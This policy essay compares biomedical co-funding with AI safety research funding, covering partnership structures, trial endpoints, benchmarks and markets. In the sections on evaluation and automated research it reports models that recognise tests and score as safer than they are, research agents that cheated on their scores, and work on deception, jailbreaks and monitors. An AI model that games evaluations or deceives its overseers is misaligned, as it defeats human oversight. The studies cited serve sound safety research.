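# Where biomedical co-funding fails as a model for AI safety research funding

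## How co-funding partnerships work in biomedicine and in AI safety

In a co-funding partnership, at least two of government, philanthropy and industry pay for one research programme under shared rules. Biomedicine has relied on such partnerships for decades. They have funded malaria drugs that few companies would have developed alone, and Alzheimer's research that rival drug companies all wanted but were unwilling to finance for each other. Since 2023, governments, foundations and AI companies have begun to jointly fund AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. This field includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended.

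The AI partnerships are young and small. Three of them (the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and a 2026 call for research on groups of interacting AI systems) total roughly $56 million.

### How the money moves

Money moves through a partnership in much the same way in both fields. Each funder first commits cash or an in-kind contribution, meaning goods or access such as chemical compounds, computing time or use of an AI model. An intermediary then receives the funders' money and runs the calls for proposals, selection and grants. The intermediary can be a charity set up for the purpose, a government institute, or one of the funders acting for the rest.

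The partnership next sets its priorities, usually by publishing a call that lists the questions it wants answered. Researchers apply, and reviewers choose among them. At this stage a funder can shape a field's findings without interfering in any experiment, by keeping an awkward question out of the call or by preferring applicants who ask easier ones. Many partnerships therefore adopt a firewall, rules that stop funders from influencing the choice of studies, their design and what researchers publish.

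Once a grant starts, the intermediary monitors it and often pays in instalments. Drug programmes commonly tie these to stage gates, points at which a project must meet set criteria to receive its next payment. The researchers then publish their results or pass them to whoever will develop them further. At the end, the funders renew their support or leave. They have influence well before that decision, because an intermediary with only one or two large funders has good reason not to offend them.

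### Three kinds of biomedical partnership

Product development partnerships are non-profit organisations that develop drugs, vaccines or tests for diseases whose patients are too poor to attract commercial investment. Examples include Medicines for Malaria Venture, founded in 1999, and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, founded in 2003. Governments and foundations supply most of the cash, while drug companies contribute compounds, laboratory work and expertise. The non-profit manages a portfolio of candidate products and drops those that look unlikely to meet a target product profile, a written specification of what the finished product must do.

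In shared research programmes, public agencies and drug companies work together on research that comes before any particular product, and the companies compete later over the drugs themselves. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health manages several of these programmes. The US Congress created this charity to raise private money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main medical research agency. In the foundation's Accelerating Medicines Partnership, launched in 2014, the NIH and a group of drug companies split the cost of looking for promising drug targets in Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes and autoimmune disease. The partners agreed to make the data public, so companies that had paid nothing could use it too.

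Pooled purchasing funds, such as Gavi (for vaccines) and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, use money from governments and private donors to buy products for poorer countries. They fit the definition of a co-funding partnership only loosely, because they mostly buy products that already exist. They still affect research, because a developer who expects a fund to buy a successful vaccine has a reason to start work on one.

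### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, leads the largest of the three AI partnerships. The UK government's grant call, *The Alignment Project*, announced a £15 million global fund in July 2025. At the launch, the government invited partners to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups.

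The founding backers came from the public, private and nonprofit sectors. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy joined them, helping to raise the total by £12 million to £27 million. Several of the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

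OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the money added in February. The announcement gives no figure for any other funder's share, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how much the project depends on companies overall.

The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The successful applicants came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000 (£27 million across 60 projects).

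Much of this money funds basic research. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, hoping to make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is closer to building a system. Its design pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

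The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. After checks on eligibility and finances, experts whom the Institute assigned to proposals as research sponsors reviewed it for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's capacity to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent several weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The Institute kept sponsors off the final panel so they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped write.

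The first stage removed most of the applications, roughly seven in every eight, and the second removed about four in ten of those that remained. The independent panel was therefore a safeguard only at the second stage. At the first stage, the Institute's own sponsors reviewed the applications, and the Institute relied on its published criteria and a rule that reviewers' conflicts of interest would be taken into account.

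Funders can also influence which projects are chosen, because the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allows each of them to review and score full applications by its own criteria. OpenAI denies having such influence. It writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million grant leaves the existing process unchanged and only pays for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, the money covers about twelve projects. OpenAI's assurance is plausible because the company joined after applications had closed and expert review was under way. But the assurance is limited to this grant and doesn't cover the other funders, who may also score applications under the Institute's rule.

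The project's total funding also combines money that may come with different terms. The Institute uses a standard funding agreement for the projects it pays for, but other funders may set their own terms. Universities and non-profits typically receive grants, while for-profit applicants may instead receive venture capital in exchange for a stake in the company. Any limits on publication depend on the funder and the project, so two researchers in the same programme could work under different rules. The Institute advised applicants to settle this with their funder before releasing results.

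Monitoring is tighter and more uniform. The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, and typically schedules a monthly call with the research sponsor. Each project ends with a report that the Institute checks against the agreed outcomes. Outside advisers guide the programme's direction and research focus. The Institute lists Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, among these advisers. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer that is not on the project's list of backers.

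In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. This did not happen as planned, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. The partnership seems to have stalled for reasons other than a lack of public money. In October, Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reported that the Institute would receive an extra £120 million, more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project, but the new spending it listed did not include another alignment round.

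### The AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent call

The AI Safety Fund is older and has no government money. Four frontier developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started it in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later announcements name Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the total at over $10 million. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members are the same four companies.

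At first, an intermediary outside the industry, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. For the first round, the fund approached researchers itself instead of holding an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* also limited the money to projects studying deployed versions of state-of-the-art general-purpose models. This condition is important for any comparison with medicine because the fund's corporate donors make some of the most widely used of those models.

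The AI Safety Fund's second round, which was open to all applicants, drew over 100 proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, who shared more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that pursue hidden aims. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund has run two rounds so far and has reserved its remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems. The Forum has managed the fund itself since the previous manager, Meridian, closed.

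The newest of the three partnerships funds research on how large numbers of AI agents built by different organisations interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call in June, with up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, and support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org. The call covers realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, stress tests of the systems that let agents identify and trust one another, and methods for overseeing many agents at once. Applications were due by 8 August, and the funders planned to announce awards in the autumn.

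Schmidt Sciences runs the call's operations. Applicants can ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for more ambitious projects, over one to two years, and companies may take part only as partners of non-profit institutions. The funders consider applications jointly. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, whichever funder pays for a proposal may add its own conditions, as in the Alignment Project.

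The three partnerships differ in how closely their company funders are involved in selecting projects. In the Alignment Project, a government institute runs the process and companies may add their own scores. An outside administrator first ran the AI Safety Fund, and an industry body now runs it. In the multi-agent call, Google DeepMind is one of the parties considering the applications. The funders also overlap. Schmidt Sciences has supported all three partnerships, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each supported two, so a researcher turned down by one partnership may find that the next has some of the same funders.

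Joint funds are also only one modest source of funding. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a commitment from one philanthropy to one alignment organisation. The grant is worth more than four times the Alignment Project, and $52 million of it is conditional on hiring and computing needs. Larger joint arrangements are appearing in neighbouring fields. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes £100 million of British government money alongside up to £200 million in model credits, computing, access and technical support that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide.

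### Why biomedicine, and where the comparison may break

Biomedical co-funding is an appealing precedent for AI safety because drug companies own compounds that academic researchers need, much as frontier developers own models and computing power that safety researchers need. Both fields also contain useful work that no company has enough reason to finance. Applicants to the multi-agent call are explicitly asked to show a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" that leaves a problem unsolved, a rationale that would also fit a neglected-disease partnership. Biomedicine has also spent decades developing contracts, conflict-of-interest rules and review procedures for programmes in which companies and governments share the costs, and adapting these takes less work than writing new ones.

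There are three doubts about whether the biomedical model transfers to AI safety, and the first concerns deliverables and markets. A malaria partnership aims to produce a medicine and can judge it by an endpoint, an outcome fixed in advance that shows whether the medicine worked. Health ministries and purchasing funds are ready to buy it. The Alignment Project accepts papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes, most of which have no comparable buyer. The contrast is weaker in other areas of biomedicine, since new antibiotics have struggled to find a paying market and Alzheimer's researchers have argued for years about what to measure.

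The second difference is that AI safety research may scrutinize its co-funders. A drug company that helps pay for the search for Alzheimer's drug targets is not under investigation, whereas a developer that pays into the AI Safety Fund may be financing a study of its own product, and a good study may embarrass it. Companies also fund some health research into the harms of their own products. Car makers and the US government have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute since 1980 to study the harm done by vehicle exhaust.

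The biomedical model may also be too slow for AI safety research. A new drug commonly takes more than ten years to reach patients, and biomedical partnerships have built their reviews, contracts and stage gates around that pace. Alignment Project grants last one year by default, and developers may replace the models under study before a grant ends. Biomedicine can move faster, as in 2020, when regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

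## Endpoints: how funders know whether the research worked

A biomedical partnership begins by writing a target product profile, which describes the product it wants. For a malaria drug, the profile might state who will take it, how many doses they will need, what share of infections it must clear and how long it must keep in a hot storeroom. Many profiles give both a minimum acceptable value and an ideal value for each item. The partners base the trial's endpoint on the profile. If they want a drug that clears 95% of infections, the final trial might count the patients who are free of parasites after 28 days, and the partners agree on that measure before the first patient enrols.

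A candidate drug reaches that trial in phases. In preclinical work, researchers test it in the laboratory and in animals. In phase 1 they look for a safe dose in a small group of people, and in phase 2 they look for signs that the drug works in patients. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A stage gate separates each phase from the next.

The product profile can start out rough. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young, Bekele and colleagues, 2020) describes the sequence for diagnostic tests. A team with a new idea for a test has a design and some preliminary data but no profile. A draft profile exists by the time the team has shown that a prototype can work, and it becomes final in early development, when the team freezes the design. At later gates, the team must show that a production line can make the test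 reliably and that the test works in the places where people will use it. A funder can therefore commit small sums while the goal is still vague and hold back large ones until everyone has agreed what the product must do.

### From success rates to a budget

Thousands of products have passed through these phases, so funders can estimate what a success will cost. Terry, Yamey and colleagues developed a spreadsheet tool for this, the Portfolio-to-Impact model, for a tropical disease research programme at the World Health Organization (*Funding global health product R&D*, 2018). It gives an average cost, duration and success rate for each phase for eleven types of product. They based the success rates and durations on records of more than 25,000 candidates, which they checked in interviews with companies, funders and product development partnerships.

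The table below shows what a partnership needs in order to expect one launch of a simple new drug, based on the model's figures. A simple drug is one that works through a mechanism already validated by other drugs.

| Phase | Candidates entering | Cost per candidate | Chance of passing | Years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 9.6 | $5.0m | 65.0% | 2.5 | $48m |
| Phase 1 | 6.2 | $2.2m | 59.7% | 1.8 | $14m |
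| Phase 2 | 3.7 | $5.8m | 38.8% | 3.4 | $22m |
| Phase 3 | 1.4 | $32.8m | 69.1% | 3.2 | $47m |

A candidate's chance of passing all four phases is 0.650 × 0.597 × 0.388 × 0.691, or about 10.4%. The partnership therefore needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.104, or 9.6, candidates for each finished drug. The last column adds up to about $131 million per launch, and a candidate that passes every phase takes nearly 11 years.

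Stage gates keep the figure this low. Taking one candidate through all four phases costs $45.8 million. Without gates, a partnership would run all 9.6 candidates to the end and spend about $440 million to get the same one drug.

The same arithmetic lets a funder compare very different projects. Launching one drug with a novel target for a poorly understood disease takes about 40 candidates and $730 million. Launching one repurposed drug with enough safety data to start in phase 2 takes about three candidates, $44 million and a little over four years. Terry and colleagues used the model to advise on a possible global fund, and concluded that it would need at least $100 million a year to fill significant gaps. By 2030 a fund of that size might have launched more than ten repurposed drugs, or a mixed handful that included one simple new drug, but probably nothing highly innovative.

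Discouraging results are also useful to funders. Young and colleagues found 41 HIV vaccine candidates in development in 2017, and their adapted version of the model predicted 0.49 launches from all of them combined. Raising that to one launch would take another 125 candidates and $2.8 billion. Given that estimate, a foundation can decide to pay for more basic immunology first.

A partnership that backs ten simple new drugs can expect about one launch on average, but if candidates succeed or fail independently, it still has about a one-in-three chance of ending with none. It would need to back 21, at roughly $286 million, for a 90% chance of at least one launch. The model uses single averages and leaves this risk out. It also omits basic research, manufacturing and regulatory fees, and given its range of cost estimates for each phase, a simple new drug could cost anywhere from $66 million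 to $197 million. Young and colleagues cite a well-known estimate of $2.6 billion for a commercial drug, though $1.2 billion of that is the return that investors forgo while they wait.

The model's inputs may also be a poor fit for neglected diseases, because they come from products for all diseases. Researchers at the Graduate Institute in Geneva (2021) tried to collect data from non-commercial programmes, but got figures from only eight of the 48 they contacted. Still, a funder who distrusts a number in the model can replace it with a better one, since everyone agrees on what the number is meant to measure.

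### The same inputs for alignment research

A funder could fill in only part of the model for alignment research. Costs and durations are easy to find. The Alignment Project's grants average £450,000 and last a year by default. Projects proposed for Anthropic's research fellowship are smaller. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports that they typically assume four months, one or two researchers and $15,000 a month of computing. The other inputs are missing or exist only for parts of the field.

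| Input | Simple new drug | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | A drug that meets its target product profile | No agreed specification |
| Phases | Four, with a gate after each | None that projects share |
| Cost and duration | Known for each phase | Known for each grant |
| Success rate | About 10%, mostly from records of 3,655 candidates | No agreed value |
| Endpoint | Set before each trial | Available for some narrow failures |

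The success rate is the most important missing figure. If one in ten of the Alignment Project's 60 grants succeeds, the £27 million fund would produce six successes at £4.5 million each. If the rate is one in a hundred, the expected number of successes falls to 0.6 and the cost of each rises to £45 million. Funders should make opposite decisions about another round in these two cases, but no one has the records to tell which applies, or the shared definition of success needed to start collecting those records.

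The word "aligned" is part of the difficulty. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs a policy research centre, similarly notes in AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers are planning AI human hybrid to prevent rogue models* that researchers test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and that nobody judges it safe for every use.

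Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, thinks human values can't supply one stable target because they differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. He also warns against calling a system misaligned simply because something later went wrong, and wants people to specify the target beforehand, as trial designers do when they set an endpoint. His objections are strong against the milestone "the system is aligned" but much weaker against "the agent takes only approved actions", because he accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

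Großmann also objects that no finite set of tests can certify a system for every situation. The same objection applies to medicine, since no trial proves a drug safe for everyone. Regulators accept statistical evidence and keep monitoring drugs after approval. Statistical evidence gives less assurance for AI, however. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. A model that handles a billion requests could still fail about a million times, and the bound holds only if the tests resemble the requests.

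### Systems that do not exist yet, and systems that recognise a test

Much alignment research is about models that nobody has built yet. A drug developer can enrol people who have malaria today, but a researcher studying whether future models could deceive their overseers has to test a weaker model and argue that the result will carry over. The argument may be good, but the funder cannot check whether it is right when the grant ends.

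In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say that alignment research done by AI agents would have to produce an overall safety assessment, a probability estimate about the next generation of AI agents that combines many separate pieces of research. Their main concern is that those pieces tend to be wrong in the same way, because researchers share assumptions and methods, and AI agents that do research may also share training data. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if the assessors misjudge how far the errors overlap, their conclusion can be wrong even when no single piece of evidence is. The reasoning behind a drug portfolio therefore applies poorly here. Backing 21 drug candidates is safer than backing ten because their failures are at least partly independent, but 21 studies that rest on one mistaken assumption offer little more protection than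 a single study.

Testing can also change the behaviour under test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model able to recognise a test may score as safer than it is. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Patients who know they are taking a new drug often report feeling better, so trial designers hide who receives the drug and who receives the placebo. Safety researchers can try to make tests more like ordinary use, but a more capable model may be better at spotting the difference, so the tests have to keep improving.

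### When a safety score measures general capability

Even if no model detects that it is being tested, a test may measure the wrong thing. For example, a truthfulness benchmark that rewards factual knowledge will favour larger models even if they are no more honest.

Ren and colleagues proposed a check for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They extracted the first principal component from a grid of models' benchmark scores. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the variation between models, and they treated it as a measure of general capability. They found that many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. Their title refers to the risk that companies will present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. The models they studied are now old and the correlations may have shifted, but researchers can repeat the check with new scores.

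A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If models become more truthful simply by becoming more capable, their users still benefit, but a co-funder has the narrower concern that the improvement would have happened without the grant.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds the correlation into a formal model of AI competition, in which a fund collects fees from AI companies and spends them on alignment research. If ρ is the correlation between the funded work and general capability, a share 1 − ρ of the money speeds up learning about safety and a share ρ speeds up capability. At ρ = 0.8, only a fifth of the money goes toward safety as the funders intended, and when the leakage is large enough, additional money makes the race more dangerous. The model is weak where it treats a correlation as a share of spending,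 because two scores can rise together across AI models without work on one causing progress on the other. It still gives funders a reason to measure ρ before they write a benchmark into a grant agreement.

Benchmarks can also lose their meaning as models improve, unlike clinical endpoints such as deaths and strokes. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a score as the system's true quality plus bias and noise, and the variance of the noise quadruples when the benchmark's validity halves. A test question is most informative when its difficulty is near the limit of what the best models can do, and it becomes less informative once models have seen it, or something like it, in training. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its release. If a grant agreement names a fixed benchmark in its first month, that benchmark may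 be too easy to be meaningful by the last payment.

### Asking experts to judge the research

Without an endpoint, funders fall back on expert judgment. Baig and colleagues tested how far experts agree about AI safety research while building a benchmark for AI models. They took 93 research proposals by people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had a model infer the questions behind them, and used those questions to generate 135 new proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

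Before any discussion, two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark, TASTE, keeps only confident judgments in which the scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on its 92 pairs at 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, but only at maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

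The 53% is more worrying for a funder than the 77%, because a selection panel has to rank every application, including those its members feel unsure about. But 53% probably understates what a good panel can do. The proposals all came from one model and may have resembled each other more than real applications do. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* calculated that each researcher had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Misreadings also accounted for 17% of the disagreement.

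Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreement to different expectations about how AI systems will behave or how well a technique will generalise, and another 21% to different weightings of importance, novelty and tractability. These are disputes about what would count as progress, so a longer meeting is unlikely to end them. Agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right either, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded.

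### When the failure is well specified

The situation is very different when researchers have a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw how the scores changed.

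The scoring rule works much like a trial endpoint. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing deception in one setting and ignoring it in another. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and ran separate multi-turn audits, in which an AI tool tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

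The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks. They closed the least for sycophancy, at 26%. All ten failures also became less common on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to larger models. Each comparison was between a model and a briefly retrained copy of itself, so growth in general capability is unlikely to explain the gains. This addresses much of the concern that Ren and colleagues raised.

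For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans submitted one-shot ideas while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the one that scored highest. The result still matters for budgets because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents worked for 800 hours on another problem with a clear score and closed 97% of the remaining performance gap, for about $18,000.

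These prices cover only the search for a solution. People had already decided which failures mattered and built valid tests for them, and Chen and colleagues found that optimising against a single benchmark produced methods that didn't generalise. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods they tried, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at Arcadia Impact, also reports some brazen cheating, along with the subtler problem that the scores agents were told to raise often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

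Chen and colleagues and Baig and colleagues measured different stages of research, so their results are compatible. AI agents are already good at reducing a failure that someone has defined, but poor at predicting which research will be valued by experts. As the cost of finding fixes falls, defining the failure and testing for it become the expensive part, and a co-funding partnership may get more from paying for those.

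### Medicine's misleading measurements

Biomedical endpoints are not always reliable. Trials that wait for deaths or strokes are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, and some surrogates have led them to badly wrong conclusions.

In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats. The treatment seemed to make sense because patients with these extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the treatment saved lives. The investigators compared drug and placebo only in patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so every participant had met the surrogate endpoint before the comparison began. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide,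 or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson et al., 1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

A safety benchmark is a surrogate endpoint too. It stands in for how a model will behave when millions of people use it, and a training method could improve the score while making that behaviour worse. Chen and colleagues say their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for failures in real use. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

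CAST also shows how a field can find out that it was wrong. The investigators could count deaths, an outcome nobody disputed, and abandon the surrogate. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate because many trials showed that drugs that lowered it also prevented strokes. Safety benchmarks have no comparable record, although Chen and colleagues took a small step towards one when they found that audit results improved as benchmark scores rose. For the gravest risks, such as a model escaping human control, researchers cannot wait for the outcome and count it.

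Biomedical funders also pay for much work that has no endpoint. The Portfolio-to-Impact model starts only after scientists have found and refined a promising compound, so it leaves out what they spent to get there. Public agencies such as the NIH support much of that earlier science through grants, without the promise of a product. Even within the model, estimates rest on little data where the science is immature. Young and colleagues assume that 5% of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria vaccines will pass phase 2, an estimate that the Gates Foundation based on 10 to 25 data points.

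Much alignment research resembles this earlier science more than it resembles a phase 3 trial, so comparing the Alignment Project with Medicines for Malaria Venture makes the project look less disciplined than it is. It is fairer to compare it with a public agency's grants for cell biology, where funders also rely on expert reviewers and expect many projects to lead nowhere. But discoveries in cell biology eventually go to people who run trials, and alignment research has no equivalent final test.

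### What funders can buy by milestone

Milestone contracts can already cover some AI safety work. A partnership could pay a team to reduce a specific failure in a specific model, provided that the agreement specifies several benchmarks, a test hidden from the team, a limit on how much capability the model can lose and an outside audit. A contract could also cover monitoring tools. Apollo Research, for instance, could agree that its monitors will detect a set share of staged cases while raising no more than a set number of false alarms. Only work like this could attract pull funding, because a funder who pays on delivery needs a specification that both sides can test.

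Benchmarks themselves are worth funding. The partners can require that two independent laboratories get the same scores from a benchmark, that the scores don't simply track general capability, and that they predict what auditors find by other methods. Esposito and Zhang argue that private producers will invest too little in good benchmarks because most of the benefit goes to others, which makes a shared fund a natural buyer. The contract should cover new questions each year as well as the first version.

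A study's milestone should be completion rather than a particular finding, because paying for a positive result would compromise the study. Morgan State University's cybersecurity comparison succeeds if the researchers recruit enough people, follow their registered plan and publish what they find.

Milestones are poorly suited to theory and long-range research. No one can say in advance what Bergemann and Morris must prove about incentives for their work to make a future AI system safer. The same is true of research on supervising models more capable than their supervisors, or on predicting failures that have not appeared yet. The Alignment Project's monthly reports can show that such a team is working and spending its money properly. If a funder also demands measurable progress, the team has a reason to drop the hard question for one where progress is easier to measure. Ordinary grants with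 renewal decisions every few years suit this work better. Because experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, a partnership might also let several reviewers each choose some of the projects, instead of averaging their scores, which favors proposals nobody dislikes.

LawZero's project falls between these groups. A reviewer can check whether its two components run and communicate in ordinary language, but not whether the design would keep a far more capable system safe. The diagnostic-test sequence could be a model for funding such projects, because its early gates require a clearer specification and only later ones require a working product. An alignment partnership could give a small first grant for an idea, then make the next payment only if the team can name a failure it expects to prevent and an experiment that could prove the team wrong.

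## Markets: who pays for and uses the results

A drug that meets its trial endpoint helps patients only once someone manufactures, buys and distributes it. Biomedical partnerships start planning for this during trials, and those plans are much of the reason companies join. AI safety partnerships have less basis for such plans, because few of their results are products and only a handful of companies could use most of them.

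### What companies gain from a biomedical partnership

A drug company that joins a product development partnership usually hopes to have something to sell. A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from filing. A company that brings a patented compound to a partnership will want to keep control of it wherever patients, insurers or governments can pay. Even a malaria drug can earn money from travellers and armies.

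In return for its funding, the partnership negotiates access terms, which are conditions on price, supply and licensing in poorer countries. The company typically keeps the rich-country market, while in poorer countries the partnership gets a low price or the right to have another manufacturer make the drug. Companies stay away if the terms are too strict, but if the terms are too loose, the partnership pays for a drug that its intended patients can't afford. Early agreement works best, because a company has little reason to make concessions once it has a successful drug.

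Companies save money by sharing research at the stage before they compete. Each member of the Accelerating Medicines Partnership can patent the drugs it develops from the shared findings, though the partnership itself doesn't give members a product. Publishing the data costs them little because their profit comes from the drugs.

Frontier developers could share the cost of safety research in the same way, but they worry that US authorities would treat cooperation between rivals as collusion. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, possibly because of this worry. A US statute on joint research offers some protection. Courts must weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harm to competition, and a company that loses a lawsuit pays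 actual damages instead of triple damages. The statute excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect developers that agreed to pause training together. Paying an intermediary to fund outside research should carry less legal risk than joint research or a joint pause, since the companies don't need to show each other their plans or unreleased models.

### Neglected diseases had buyers

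Product development partnerships exist because neglected diseases had no commercial market, so the lack of a market for AI safety research can't alone explain why the biomedical model fails there. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011) write in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* that drug companies had long avoided developing vaccines for poor countries because they saw little prospect of an attractive return.

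Vaccines for these diseases did have an identifiable buyer. A health ministry knows roughly how many children are born each year, Gavi can pay for their vaccines, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, can place the order. Vaccines are also easy to hand over, because a nurse can give one without knowing how its inventors designed it, and the manufacturer doesn't have to change how the clinic works.

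A company with a known buyer can still lose money. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, warns that a few large buyers can push prices so low that inventors never recover their costs. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The company must build its factory before it negotiates, and by then the buyer knows the company will accept almost any price above the cost of making another dose. A company that expects this builds a smaller factory or none at all.

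### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Funders can use push funding, which pays for research in advance, or pull funding, which pays only when someone delivers a specified result. A prize is the simplest kind of pull funding. Another is an advance market commitment, in which funders promise to buy a product at a set price if a company makes one that meets their specification. Because funders commit to the price before the company invests, they can't push it down after the company has spent money on development.

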